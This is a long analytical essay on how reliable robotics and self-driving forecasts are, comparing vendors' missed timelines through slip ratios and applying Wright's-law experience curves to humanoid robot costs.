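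An older survey points the same way, less clearly. In 2016, researchers asked 352 AI scientists to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged in 2023 that their forecasts had been about right overall. By then, software could write school essays, but machines still could not fold laundry. The video game Angry Birds was also beyond them, though it requires no physical skill.

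People in the robot business are themselves cautious about timelines. At a humanoid robot conference in December 2025, Fortune found plenty of scepticism, including from Cosima du Pasquier, who said humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb". Her company works on robots' sense of touch, so she would benefit if robot makers agreed that touch was the missing piece. In March 2026, experts at the Boao Forum, a business and policy conference in China, said humanoids would take two to ten years to reach the market at scale, according to Caixin Global.

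A shortage of training data is one reason for the caution. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) lists high-quality data among the factors that will determine how fast robotics advances. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but most robot data still has to be recorded. Caixin Global puts the existing stock at around 100,000 hours and reports that Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of the AI company SenseTime, expects it to reach 10 million. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, but 5,000 robots working 2,000 hours each would produce that much in a year, and manufacturers built more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025. If a person had to guide each robot while it recorded, the job would also need 5,000 full-time operators.

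The finding about AI should therefore apply to some vendor forecasts better than others. A robot's software can be copied, so an improvement can reach every compatible machine already in use. Forecasts of what existing robots will be able to do may therefore behave somewhat like AI forecasts. Forecasts of how many robots a factory will build are much less similar. Price forecasts are a mixed case. In July 2026, 112 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 74 percent that a general-purpose robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video will be commercially available before 2030. Many robots already cost less than that, so the doubt is mainly about whether such a robot will be able to learn from video.

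### A promise without a date

A post on the fan forum Tesla Motors Club (2017) complained that analysts judge Tesla by its missed timelines when they should judge it by results. Judging by results seems fair, but a reader still has to decide when to check them. If someone says that robots will eventually do most factory work, and they don't do it by 2035 or even 2050, the claim could still come true. No outcome by a particular year can contradict it, just as nothing can soon contradict a sceptic who writes "no earlier than 2100".

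Old AI forecasts show how late a prediction can be and still count as right. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) notes that it took until 1997, a slip of 29 years and a slip ratio of 3.9. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. If that came true in 2035, the slip ratio would be 70 ÷ 20 = 3.5, better than for chess. A generous scorer could then call Simon late but right, even though his prediction would have come true too late to help anyone planning a factory in 1965.

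Delay lowers the return on preparing for a robot, even if the robot eventually works. Suppose a company spends $100 on preparation and gets back $200 on the day the robot works. If the robot works after two years, as promised, the return is 41 percent a year. If it takes six years, the return is 12 percent a year, and if it takes twelve, 6 percent, which may not cover the cost of borrowing the money.

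Supporters could make their view testable by fixing the allowed delay in advance, for example by counting a forecast as right if it comes true within three times the promised period. The Model 3 would pass, the Cybertruck would narrowly pass, and the chess forecast would fail. The 2017 forecast that people would leave for Mars in 2024 would stay open until 2038. Three is an arbitrary multiple, but setting any limit beforehand is better than deciding whether a delay was acceptable after the robot arrives.

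They would also have to say whether a forecast counts as right when the technology arrives but another company delivers it. IBM, not Simon or Newell, built the computer that won at chess. General Motors was right that driverless taxis were coming, but it closed Cruise, and Waymo is carrying the passengers.

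## The view that production volume predicts cost better than promises do

A third group of forecasters estimates what a machine will cost from the number that the whole industry has built, so they don't need to know which company will succeed or what it has promised. The idea comes from Theodore Wright, who observed in 1936 that airplanes became cheaper to make as manufacturers made more of them. Researchers have since found the same pattern in solar panels, memory chips and beer, and they call it Wright's law or the experience curve.

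Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Going from 10,000 robots to 20,000 therefore lowers the cost by the same percentage as going from 10 million to 20 million, so early cost reductions require far fewer additional robots than later ones.

### The formula

If X is cumulative production and a is the cost of the first unit, then

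cost = a × X^b

where b is a negative number. Taking logarithms gives log cost = log a + b × log X, which is a straight line with slope b. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^b.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated b at −0.38 for solar panels from 41 years of data. Since 2^−0.38 is about 0.77, each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by about 23 percent. Their estimates for other products imply learning rates of about 44 percent for transistors, 15 percent for beer and 5 percent for wind turbines. Early studies put the typical rate at 20 percent, and forecasts of robot prices still tend to start from that figure. Lafond and colleagues think those studies almost surely drew on an unrepresentative set of products.

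A learning rate means little for a product whose output barely grows. The estimate for milk, based on performance instead of cost, is 83 percent. Cumulative milk production grew by less than 1 percent a year, so this estimate comes from attributing 78 years of improvement to less than one doubling of cumulative production.

Wright's law describes a correlation between cumulative production and falling unit costs, and several things could produce it. Workers and engineers may learn from each unit they make. Larger factories may also make each unit more cheaply, companies that expect to sell more may spend more on research, and a price cut may itself raise sales. Ordering a lot of robots would therefore do less to make them cheap if research caused most of the decline in cost.

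### Why a yearly trend often does as well

The simplest rival to Wright's law is a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, whatever the volume. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied much more between technologies than between formulas. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast badly, because its extra parameter let it fit noise.

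Wright's and Moore's laws give similar answers because production usually grows at a fairly steady rate. If cumulative production grows by the same percentage every year, it doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling becomes a fixed percentage fall per year. For solar panels, the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year, so production doubled every 2.2 years. Multiplying 0.318 by the Wright's law exponent of −0.38 gives −0.121, or a price fall of about 11 percent a year. Lafond and colleagues measured the yearly trend directly and also got −0.121.

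Cumulative production tends to grow steadily even when yearly output is erratic, because one unusual year adds little to everything made before it. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the yearly growth of aluminum output varied six times as much as the growth of cumulative production.

When production grows steadily, cost data can't show whether volume or time brings costs down. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, and a yearly trend give different forecasts only when growth changes. If solar production had suddenly sped up so that cumulative production doubled every year, Wright's law would give a price 73 percent lower after five years, and the yearly trend a price 45 percent lower. Forecasts of cheap humanoids nearly always assume such a boom, so they depend on the prediction that costs fall faster when production grows faster, which data from steady growth can't test.

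### Replaying past forecasts

Lafond and colleagues tested the experience curve on the past costs of 51 products. For each product, they estimated the curve's exponent from six years of data, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. They then moved the six-year window along and repeated this. They also derived a formula for how large the errors should be, and the actual errors roughly matched it.

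The formula is

expected squared error = σ² × (h + F² ÷ S)

The error is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast cost. The noise, σ, is the typical size of the yearly cost changes that the curve doesn't explain, and h is the number of years ahead. F is the total growth in the logarithm of cumulative production over the forecast period, and S is the sum of the squares of that logarithm's yearly growth in the past data.

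The h term accounts for new shocks, such as a shortage of parts, which accumulate with each future year. The F² ÷ S term accounts for uncertainty about the exponent, which sets the slope of the line. A small mistake in the slope causes little error near the data, but the error grows as the forecaster extends the line further.

Suppose a forecaster has five yearly changes and looks ten years ahead, with steady growth of r a year and noise of 0.15, about the level for solar panels. Then F is 10r and S is 5r², so r cancels out and F² ÷ S = 100 ÷ 5 = 20. The expected squared error is 0.0225 × (10 + 20) = 0.675. Its square root is 0.82, so the typical error is a factor of e^0.82, or about 2.3, in either direction.

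For a forecast price of $10,000, that means a range of about $4,400 to $22,700, and the true price should fall outside it about one time in three. The 95 percent range is about $2,000 to $50,000. Both ranges are slightly too narrow, because a shock in one year often carries over into the next. Lafond and colleagues' average correction for this raises the typical factor from 2.3 to 2.5. With data on 20 yearly changes, the uncorrected factor would fall to 1.8.

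A sudden boom widens the error because F grows while S, which depends only on the past, stays the same.

| Yearly growth of cumulative production after the forecast | h + F² ÷ S | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 30 | factor of 2.3 |
| Twice as fast | 90 | factor of 4.1 |
| Three times as fast | 190 | factor of 7.9 |

If growth were three times as fast, a $10,000 forecast would be compatible with anything from $1,300 to $79,000. A past boom narrows the range, because large swings in production make it easier to measure how production relates to cost.

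These tests have two limits that matter for robots. Lafond and colleagues gave each forecast the production figures that actually followed, so their results leave out errors in predicting volume. Someone who also has to guess future volume will do worse. The study also drew its products from published experience curves and kept only those that had improved significantly. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most technologies have not become cheaper after inflation, so a new product may not belong in that group.

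### Solar panels and batteries against the experts

The best argument for using the curve is how badly forecasters did without it. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how quickly the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year, and no projection reached 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year, or about 80 percent over the decade, compared with the 23 percent implied by the average projection. A 2010 forecast based on plain Wright's law was far more accurate.

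Many of the models behind such projections did include Wright's law, but the modellers had added limits, such as a floor on the cost of solar and a cap on how fast countries could install it. Without limits, the models would have projected solar construction faster than seemed physically or socially possible. But solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and the modellers would have done better to rely on Wright's law alone.

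Way and colleagues also tested experience-curve forecasts on past data for wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the forecasts' 95 percent ranges. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate because the data covered a short period and were volatile, though the ranges were wide enough to allow for this.

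*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' past forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts from four statistical methods based on either production volume or time. The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. Both the experts and the methods were too pessimistic for five of the six, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an institute that took part in the study. The researchers warned against concluding that models usually beat experts, since they had tested only a few related technologies over at most ten years.

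Later work supports the same conclusion. Wind experts surveyed in 2020 expected 2050 costs to be about half what experts had predicted in 2015, because costs had fallen so fast in between (*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*). *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

This is good evidence that the curve predicts cost better than cautious outsiders do, but vendors tend to be too optimistic instead. None of these studies compared the curve with manufacturers' own promised prices. A solar company that promised in 2010 to cut costs by 15 percent a year would have sounded like a typical over-optimistic vendor, but its forecast would have been right.

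The case for preferring the curve to a vendor's price is therefore more indirect. A vendor can choose whatever price helps sell the product or attract investors, while anyone can check a learning rate against past data. But that check protects against bias only if the data exist and the forecaster doesn't choose the learning rate to suit the conclusion.

### Todd's humanoid estimate

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, published in January 2025, Benjamin Todd, who later scored the AI forecasts, applied the experience curve to humanoids. He assumed that a humanoid cost about $100,000 and that makers produced perhaps 10,000 a year. He used solar's learning rate of 20 percent, the middle of a range from 5 to 40 percent across industries. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, so the price would fall to $100,000 × 0.8^10, or about $10,700, which is roughly what it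 costs to make a car.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, extends this to a world that makes a billion robots a year. It assumes that makers have produced 100,000 humanoids and that cumulative production grows 100,000-fold, or 16.6 doublings. At a 20 percent learning rate, the price falls by 97.5 percent, from $100,000 to about $2,500. The table applies Todd's range of learning rates to both volumes.

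| Learning rate | After 10 doublings | After 16.6 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 | $42,700 |
| 10% | $34,900 | $17,400 |
| 20% | $10,700 | $2,500 |
| 30% | $2,800 | $270 |
| 40% | $600 | $21 |

The learning rate matters most in the calculation. Many real products have rates between 10 and 30 percent, and across that range the price after ten doublings varies by a factor of 12. At 10 percent a humanoid would cost as much as a new car, and at 30 percent as much as a good laptop.

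The $21 robot at the bottom right of the table is absurd. Todd puts a humanoid's weight at about 80 kilograms, so the robot would cost 26 cents a kilogram, against nearly $7 for a car on Todd's figures. The cost of raw materials must stop the fall somewhere, just as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) found that the price of coal sets a floor under the cost of coal power. The solar modellers set their floors far too high, so a floor for robots should be based on what the materials cost, rather than on a sense that a price sounds too low.

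Todd thinks humanoids could eventually cost $1,000 because they need only about a tenth of a car's materials, and he doubles this to $2,000 in case fine motor control stays expensive. He bases this estimate on weight instead of the experience curve. If the price fell 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, starting from 10,000 robots, it would not reach $2,000 until makers had produced nearly 2 billion.

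### Choosing a learning rate without data

Nobody has a reliable learning rate for humanoids. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) says that trustworthy experience-curve data for robots don't exist, and instead lists how many doublings of cumulative production it takes to halve costs in other sectors. It takes 1 to 2.5 doublings in hardware industries, 1 to 10 in chemicals and 2 to 10 in energy, which corresponds to learning rates from 50 percent down to about 7 percent. The only figure for robots, one doubling, comes from ARK Invest, which sells funds that hold technology shares and doesn't publish the raw data.

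Fusion costs are even harder to forecast from production volume. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) describes fusion's learning curves as poorly constrained because there are no commercial plants. Humanoid makers have sold thousands of robots, but their prices don't form a usable series because the robots keep changing. A robot that dances is a different product from one that packs boxes. Nagy and colleagues used only technologies whose unit of output stayed the same, such as a kilogram of a chemical.

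Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers sell basic four-legged robots for about $1,600, more than 90 percent below the price of Boston Dynamics' machines. At a 20 percent learning rate, a fall that large would take about ten doublings of cumulative production. But the Chinese robots are simpler and less capable, so part of the price difference has nothing to do with production experience.

Another way to choose a learning rate is to ask engineers how complex a design is and how much it must be altered for each customer, then use the rates of existing technologies that are similar in both respects. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a 2024 test of this method on solar panels, wind turbines and concentrated solar power, in which the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs. For robots, the method would probably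 give a higher rate for the body, which a factory makes in identical copies, than for the work of fitting it into a particular warehouse.

The forecaster also has to decide which production to count. A humanoid contains cameras, batteries and bearings that other industries already buy in huge numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that even a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1 percent of the cameras now made. Doubling the number of humanoids would barely increase the cumulative production of cameras, so it shouldn't make cameras much cheaper.

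Suppose such parts account for 30 percent of a $100,000 robot and their prices don't change, while the cost of the other 70 percent falls by 20 percent per doubling. After ten doublings, the robot costs $30,000 + $7,500 = $37,500. Applying the 20 percent decline to the whole robot would give $10,700. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and parts from other industries may get cheaper for unrelated reasons. Still, the forecast depends on whether the robot is modeled with one curve or part by part. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) makes the same point about electrolyzers, where reasonable models with identical learning rates give materially different costs.

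The starting total also affects the predicted price, though less. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. At that rate, makers would have built 4,000 in 2024 and 1,000 in 2023, for a total of about 21,000 by the end of 2025. Forethought's paper assumed 100,000. Starting from 21,000, it would take 18.8 doublings to reach the same final total, and the price would be about $1,500 instead of $2,500.

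### When the volume arrives

The experience curve predicts cost at a given production volume but not when production will reach that volume, so a price forecast with a date also needs a forecast of output. If that output forecast is a vendor's production target, the price forecast will reflect the vendor's optimism.

The dates depend heavily on how fast output grows. Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly output of several kinds of robot doubled between 2022 and 2025. If output grows at a constant rate, cumulative production doubles at the same pace, so ten doublings would take the following times.

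| Type of robot | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 months | 5 years |
| Four-legged robots | 10 months | 8 years |
| Drones | 33 months | 28 years |
| Wheeled robots | 42 months | 35 years |
| Robotic arms | 98 months | 82 years |

On these figures, the same fall in price could take five years or most of a century. Denain and Rivière doubt the humanoid rate will last, because output started from almost nothing and purchases for research or marketing do not reliably predict later demand. They also find that the world currently makes enough precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints, for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

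They imagined a boom in which humanoids became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Ten doublings from the 21,000 robots made by the end of 2025 would bring the total to about 22 million. If output stayed level after 2030, reaching that total would take roughly another 7 to 14 years at the lower rates and 2 to 4 at the higher ones. So even with a sudden leap in ability, Todd's $10,700 robot would probably arrive in the 2030s or 2040s.

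Todd is more optimistic about speed. Car factories produce about 135 billion kilograms of vehicles a year, and he estimates that if they switched to making robots at half that efficiency, they could make about a billion a year, perhaps within five years. He adds that without car factories, increasing production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year, though advanced AI could speed this up. He invites information from people who know manufacturing, which suggests the estimate is rough.

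Some forecasters state their volume assumption. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching cargo into space has closely followed Wright's law. It projects a fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040, provided that cargo keeps growing at 13.3 percent a year, its average rate since 2010. The paper also gives slower and faster cases. In its data, costs began to fall faster per doubling around 2010, so a curve fitted to earlier launches would have missed much of the decline SpaceX brought about.

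The curve is most useful to someone who can decide the volume. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) applies investment theory to technologies. In its model, investors choose how much of each technology to produce, and that choice affects its later cost. A government that funds a million robots could use the curve this way. A robot maker can decide how many to build, but its sales depend on customers.

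The curve can also test a vendor's promised price, but not its promised date. Musk's $30,000 price for Optimus depends on Tesla making a million a year. If the average humanoid cost $100,000 when makers had produced 21,000, a 20 percent learning rate would bring the cost to $30,000 after 5.4 doublings, or about 900,000 robots. Musk's price would then be reasonable for an industry producing a million a year. At a 10 percent learning rate, it would take 11.4 doublings, or about 59 million robots, and $30,000 would be far too low.

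## Do missed dates follow a pattern? Self-driving vehicles, 2012 to 2026

Car makers, taxi apps and software companies have been giving dates for self-driving vehicles since at least 2012. Most of those dates have passed, so the industry is a good case for studying how vendors' timelines go wrong.

The table scores sixteen prominent promises as of 5 December 2026. A company that promised a driverless service gets credit from the day the public could ride with no employee in the car, even if remote staff could assist the car. A promise for a given year is due on 31 December of that year.

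| Who and when | Promise | Due | Outcome | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, Sep 2012 | Ordinary people riding within five years | Sep 2017 | Oct 2020, near Phoenix | 3 years | 1.6 |
| Ford, Aug 2016 | Ride-hailing cars with no steering wheel in 2021 | Dec 2021 | Unmet; its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 | at least 4.9 years | at least 1.9 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, Sep 2016 | Most Lyft rides self-driving within five years | Sep 2021 | Unmet; Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 | at least 5.2 years | at least 2.0 |
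| Elon Musk, Oct 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | Dec 2017 | Unmet | at least 8.9 years | at least 8.4 |
| General Motors, Nov 2017 | Cruise robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Dec 2019 | June 2022, San Francisco; closed Dec 2024 | 2.5 years | 2.2 |
| Waymo, Jan 2018 | Driverless rides for the public that year | Dec 2018 | Oct 2020 | 1.8 years | 2.9 |
| Musk, Apr 2019 | Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Dec 2020 | Jan 2026, Austin | 5.1 years | 4.0 |
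| Aurora, July 2021 | Driverless trucks in late 2023 | Dec 2023 | Late Apr 2025 | 1.3 years | 1.5 |
| Aurora, Oct 2024 | Driverless trucks in April 2025 | Apr 2025 | Late Apr 2025 | none | 1.0 |
| Musk, Jan 2025 | Unsupervised paid rides in Austin in June | June 2025 | Jan 2026 | 7 months | 2.4 |
| Waymo, May 2025 | About 2,000 more cars by the end of 2026 | Dec 2026 | Oct 2026 or earlier | early | at most 0.9 |
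| Tesla, Oct 2025 | Robotaxis in 8 to 10 metro areas | Dec 2025 | Nov 2026 | 10 months | 5.5 |
| Waymo, Nov 2025 | First San Diego riders in mid-2026 | June 2026 | Sep 2026 | 2 months | 1.3 |
| Waymo, Jan 2026 | Five more cities in 2026 | Dec 2026 | Nine by Sep 2026 | early | at most 0.7 |
| Tesla, Jan 2026 | Cybercab production starts in April | Apr 2026 | Apr 2026 | none | 1.0 |
| Tesla, Jan 2026 | Seven more cities by the end of June | June 2026 | Nov 2026 | 4 months | 1.9 |

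The median slip ratio is about 2, so the typical promise took about twice as long as the company said. The median barely changes if the three unmet promises never come true. But this isn't a random sample. People remember the older promises mostly because they failed, and some of the recent ones are included because companies kept them. The 2017 executive forecasts that Brooks collected are even less typical.

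### Musk's moving date

Musk has given dates for self-driving Teslas far more often than anyone else in the industry. Of his 37 well-documented forecasts between September 2013 and January 2026, 28 failed and three are due at the end of 2026. Four came true only in part. For example, the Austin service opened on time in June 2025 but with a safety monitor in each car. Two came true as stated, but the achievements were small. One car drove itself from the factory to its buyer in June 2025, and Cybercab production began very slowly in April 2026.

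Musk kept forecasting roughly the same thing, so his record can show whether slips shrink as the event gets closer. The next table measures nine of his forecasts against late January 2026, when Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin with no employee in the car. Using that date is generous to Musk, because he often meant that a customer's own car would drive itself almost anywhere, and Tesla's customers still have to supervise theirs.

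| Forecast made | Time promised | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2015 | 3 years | 7.3 years | 3.4 |
| Dec 2015 | 2 years | 8.1 years | 5.0 |
| Nov 2018 | 14 months | 6.1 years | 6.2 |
| Apr 2019 | 20 months | 5.1 years | 4.0 |
| July 2020 | 6 months | 5.1 years | 12 |
| Jan 2021 | 11 months | 4.1 years | 5.4 |
| Apr 2022 | 9 months | 3.1 years | 5.3 |
| May 2023 | 8 months | 2.1 years | 4.3 |
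| Oct 2024 | 14 months | 3 weeks | 1.1 |

The slip fell from eight years to two between 2015 and 2023 without any improvement in forecasting. If someone forecasts "this year" every year, each new forecast is automatically one year closer to the actual date. The slip ratio doesn't have this flaw, and it stayed at 4 or more from December 2015 until 2023. It fell only with the October 2024 forecast for Texas and California. Tesla was three weeks late in Texas, and its California cars still have safety drivers.

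Musk's past errors would have been a useful guide to when the service would arrive. By May 2023, his December 2015 forecast had already taken 3.7 times as long as promised, and his July 2020 forecast six times as long. Multiplying his new forecast of about seven and a half months by those ratios gives a date between September 2025 and February 2027. The service arrived in January 2026. This method required no knowledge of the technology, but it assumed that the service would eventually arrive.

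A short deadline didn't make Musk more accurate. In February 2018 he said Tesla could probably do the coast-to-coast drive in three months, "six months at the outside", and Tesla has still not done it. The kept promises were all made after the hard part already worked. Tesla had built a Cybercab before it promised production in April, and Waymo was bringing new cities a service that it already ran elsewhere. Aurora had tested its trucks for years with drivers aboard before it set an April 2025 target.

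Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, counts reliability in nines, as Brooks does, to explain why the last stretch takes so long. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demo that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and that each additional nine takes the same amount of work. Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that rate, a car that needed three more would be five to seven and a half years away, although it might already look nearly finished to a passenger. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo around 2014 and thought the product was very close, but the public could not ride without a safety driver until six years later.

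Musk has often named regulators as the main uncertainty, and in April 2020 he called their approval "the big unknown". But Texas did not require a special state permit for driverless cars when Tesla launched in Austin in 2025, and Tesla still kept monitors in its cars for seven months. Regulators matter more to a company whose cars are ready. Waymo promised in November 2025 that San Diego would get its first riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News, which depended on approval from the state's utilities commission. The commission approved the service in mid-August, and Compton reported the public opening on 2 September. Most of that two-month slip was therefore outside Waymo's control.

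### Do companies learn?

Promises made since October 2024 have a median slip ratio of 1.2. The median for the eight promises made up to 2021 is about 3.5, assuming the unmet ones are never met. Waymo improved the most. It opened its driverless service in 2020, almost two years late, but has met or nearly met its recent targets for cars and cities.

Part of this improvement comes from companies promising different things. Opening a tenth city with a car that already drives in nine is easier than building the car, and Waymo has become careful about forecasting harder goals. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said in 2025 that he tends to avoid specific predictions about when cars will be able to drive anywhere in any conditions.

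Aurora first forecast a launch in late 2023, then postponed it to 2024 and finally to April 2025, a date it met. As with Musk, only the last forecast was accurate, and customers waited sixteen months longer than Aurora first said.

Five more promises fall due on 31 December 2026, and Waymo and Tesla will probably miss all of them:

- Waymo planned to give a million paid rides a week and was giving just over half a million in November.
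- Waymo reportedly wanted 8,000 cars and had about 4,500 in November.
- Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would have fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the United States, including dozens of major cities. It runs them in eight metro areas.
- Musk predicted in April 2025 that millions of Teslas would be driving themselves in the second half of 2026.
- Musk was confident in July 2025 that owners could add their own cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet in 2026. Tesla now says 2027.

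If all five end up with slip ratios above 2.4, the median for recent promises will rise from 1.2 to 2.4. So the evidence that companies have learned is weaker than it looks in the first table, and it applies mainly to modest promises about the next few months.

### Where the services stand in late 2026

Waymo operates in 15 US metro areas. From the company's recall filings, the forecasting site FutureSearch infers that its fleet grew 16 percent between June and November, from 3,871 to 4,488 vehicles. The June figure may not cover the whole fleet, because that recall was limited to cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

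Waymo's weekly paid rides are harder to track. The company announced 500,000 a week in March 2026 and was still saying "over half a million" on 17 November. FutureSearch thinks the true number is between 550,000 and 700,000, partly because weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. FutureSearch expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 weekly rides early in 2027 and gives a 10 percent chance of a figure above 880,000.

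Miles are a poor guide to rides, though. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used data that California requires robotaxi companies to file. From the second quarter to the third, Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in the state but gave 3 percent fewer rides, and 47.9 percent of its miles had no rider aboard. Rides reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September, but that was only 8 percent above the peak in April. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were driving empty to prepare for new areas.

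Waymo has also had to withdraw freeway service after launching it. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the US road-safety regulator NHTSA published from Waymo's own account. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

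Waymo told reporters that it expected to resume the routes "soon", according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The recall filing says freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but Hubbard puts the return at the end of July and says access came back gradually. Both dates could be right if Waymo started with a few cars.

The problem came back after the fix, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, its second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems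 (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo's overall safety record in California improved over the same period. It reported 201 collisions in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove farther.

The tables count a promise as kept on the first day the service ran, which favors the vendors because some launches were later reversed. Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks of its launch, at the request of the truck maker PACCAR, and Cruise closed two and a half years after its paid service began.

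Tesla's service is smaller than Waymo's. It runs cars with no supervisor inside in eight metro areas in Texas and Florida, counting Dallas and Fort Worth separately, and still uses safety drivers in the Bay Area. Its unsupervised cars had driven more than 3.3 million miles in total by October, a distance Waymo now covers in about four days. Tesla passed Waymo in November in the number of vehicles on the Texas register, and had 1,958 there on 4 December, including 1,224 Cybercabs, its two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals. But the register lists vehicles that may operate, whether or not they are carrying passengers.

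Tesla's expansion also shows how much a forecast's score can depend on what is counted. In October 2025, Tesla planned to reach 8 to 10 metro areas by the end of the year, according to CBT News. It ended the year with two, both with human monitors in the cars. In July 2026, Tesla reported seven, according to PBS, but one was the Bay Area, where the cars had safety drivers. On 9 November 2026, it reached eight with no monitor or safety driver in the car.

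### Programs that ended before the promise came true

A slip ratio can be calculated only if the vendor eventually delivers. Uber, Lyft, Ford and General Motors, four of the eight companies whose promises appear in this section, sold or closed their self-driving programs. Uber agreed to sell its unit to Aurora in December 2020, Lyft sold its unit to Toyota in April 2021, and Ford-backed Argo AI closed in October 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. By then Cruise had delivered on its promise, two and a half years late, and had run about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona.

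Uber, Lyft and Ford all gave up within about a year of their due dates. That makes sense if the dates had justified the spending, because investors and parent companies reconsider the cost when a date approaches and the product isn't close. A forecaster in 2017 who doubled every promised timeline would have expected Ford's car by about 2027 and been wrong, because no multiple of the promised time is right for a program that ends. Forecasters therefore need to estimate separately how likely the vendor is to quit.

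The closures matter less to someone who wants to know when a technology will arrive than to someone who has signed a contract with one vendor. Passengers don't much care which company provides the service, and Lyft now works with Waymo in Nashville.

### Fleet sizes

Companies have missed their fleet-size targets by far more than their deadlines. The ratio in this table is the promised fleet size divided by the size the company reached.

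| Who and when | Promised | Reached | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 82,000 cars from Jaguar and Chrysler | 4,488 vehicles in all, Nov 2026 | 18 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Potentially a million trips a day | About 71,000 a day, Nov 2026 | 14 |
| Musk, Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | 1,958 on the Texas register, Dec 2026 | about 500 |
| Baidu, Nov 2021 | Robotaxis in 65 cities by 2025 | 22 cities, Oct 2025 | 3 |
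| Tesla, Oct 2025 | At least 8 metro areas by the end of 2025 | 2 | 4 |
| Waymo, Jan 2026 | 5 more cities in 2026 | 9 by Sep 2026 | 0.6 |

Several of these comparisons favor the vendor because they measure a promise that was due years earlier against the 2026 fleet. Tesla, for example, had no robotaxis when Musk's million were due. Waymo's deals were for "up to" 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans, so strictly it broke no promise. Uber's 2017 agreement to take up to 24,000 Volvos between 2019 and 2021 also set only a maximum.

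Fleet errors are larger because a delay compounds. If a company expects its fleet to double every year and everything happens five years late, the fleet on the due date is 2^5, or 32, times smaller than promised. A late start therefore affects estimates of how many jobs robots will take in a given year more than its slip ratio suggests.

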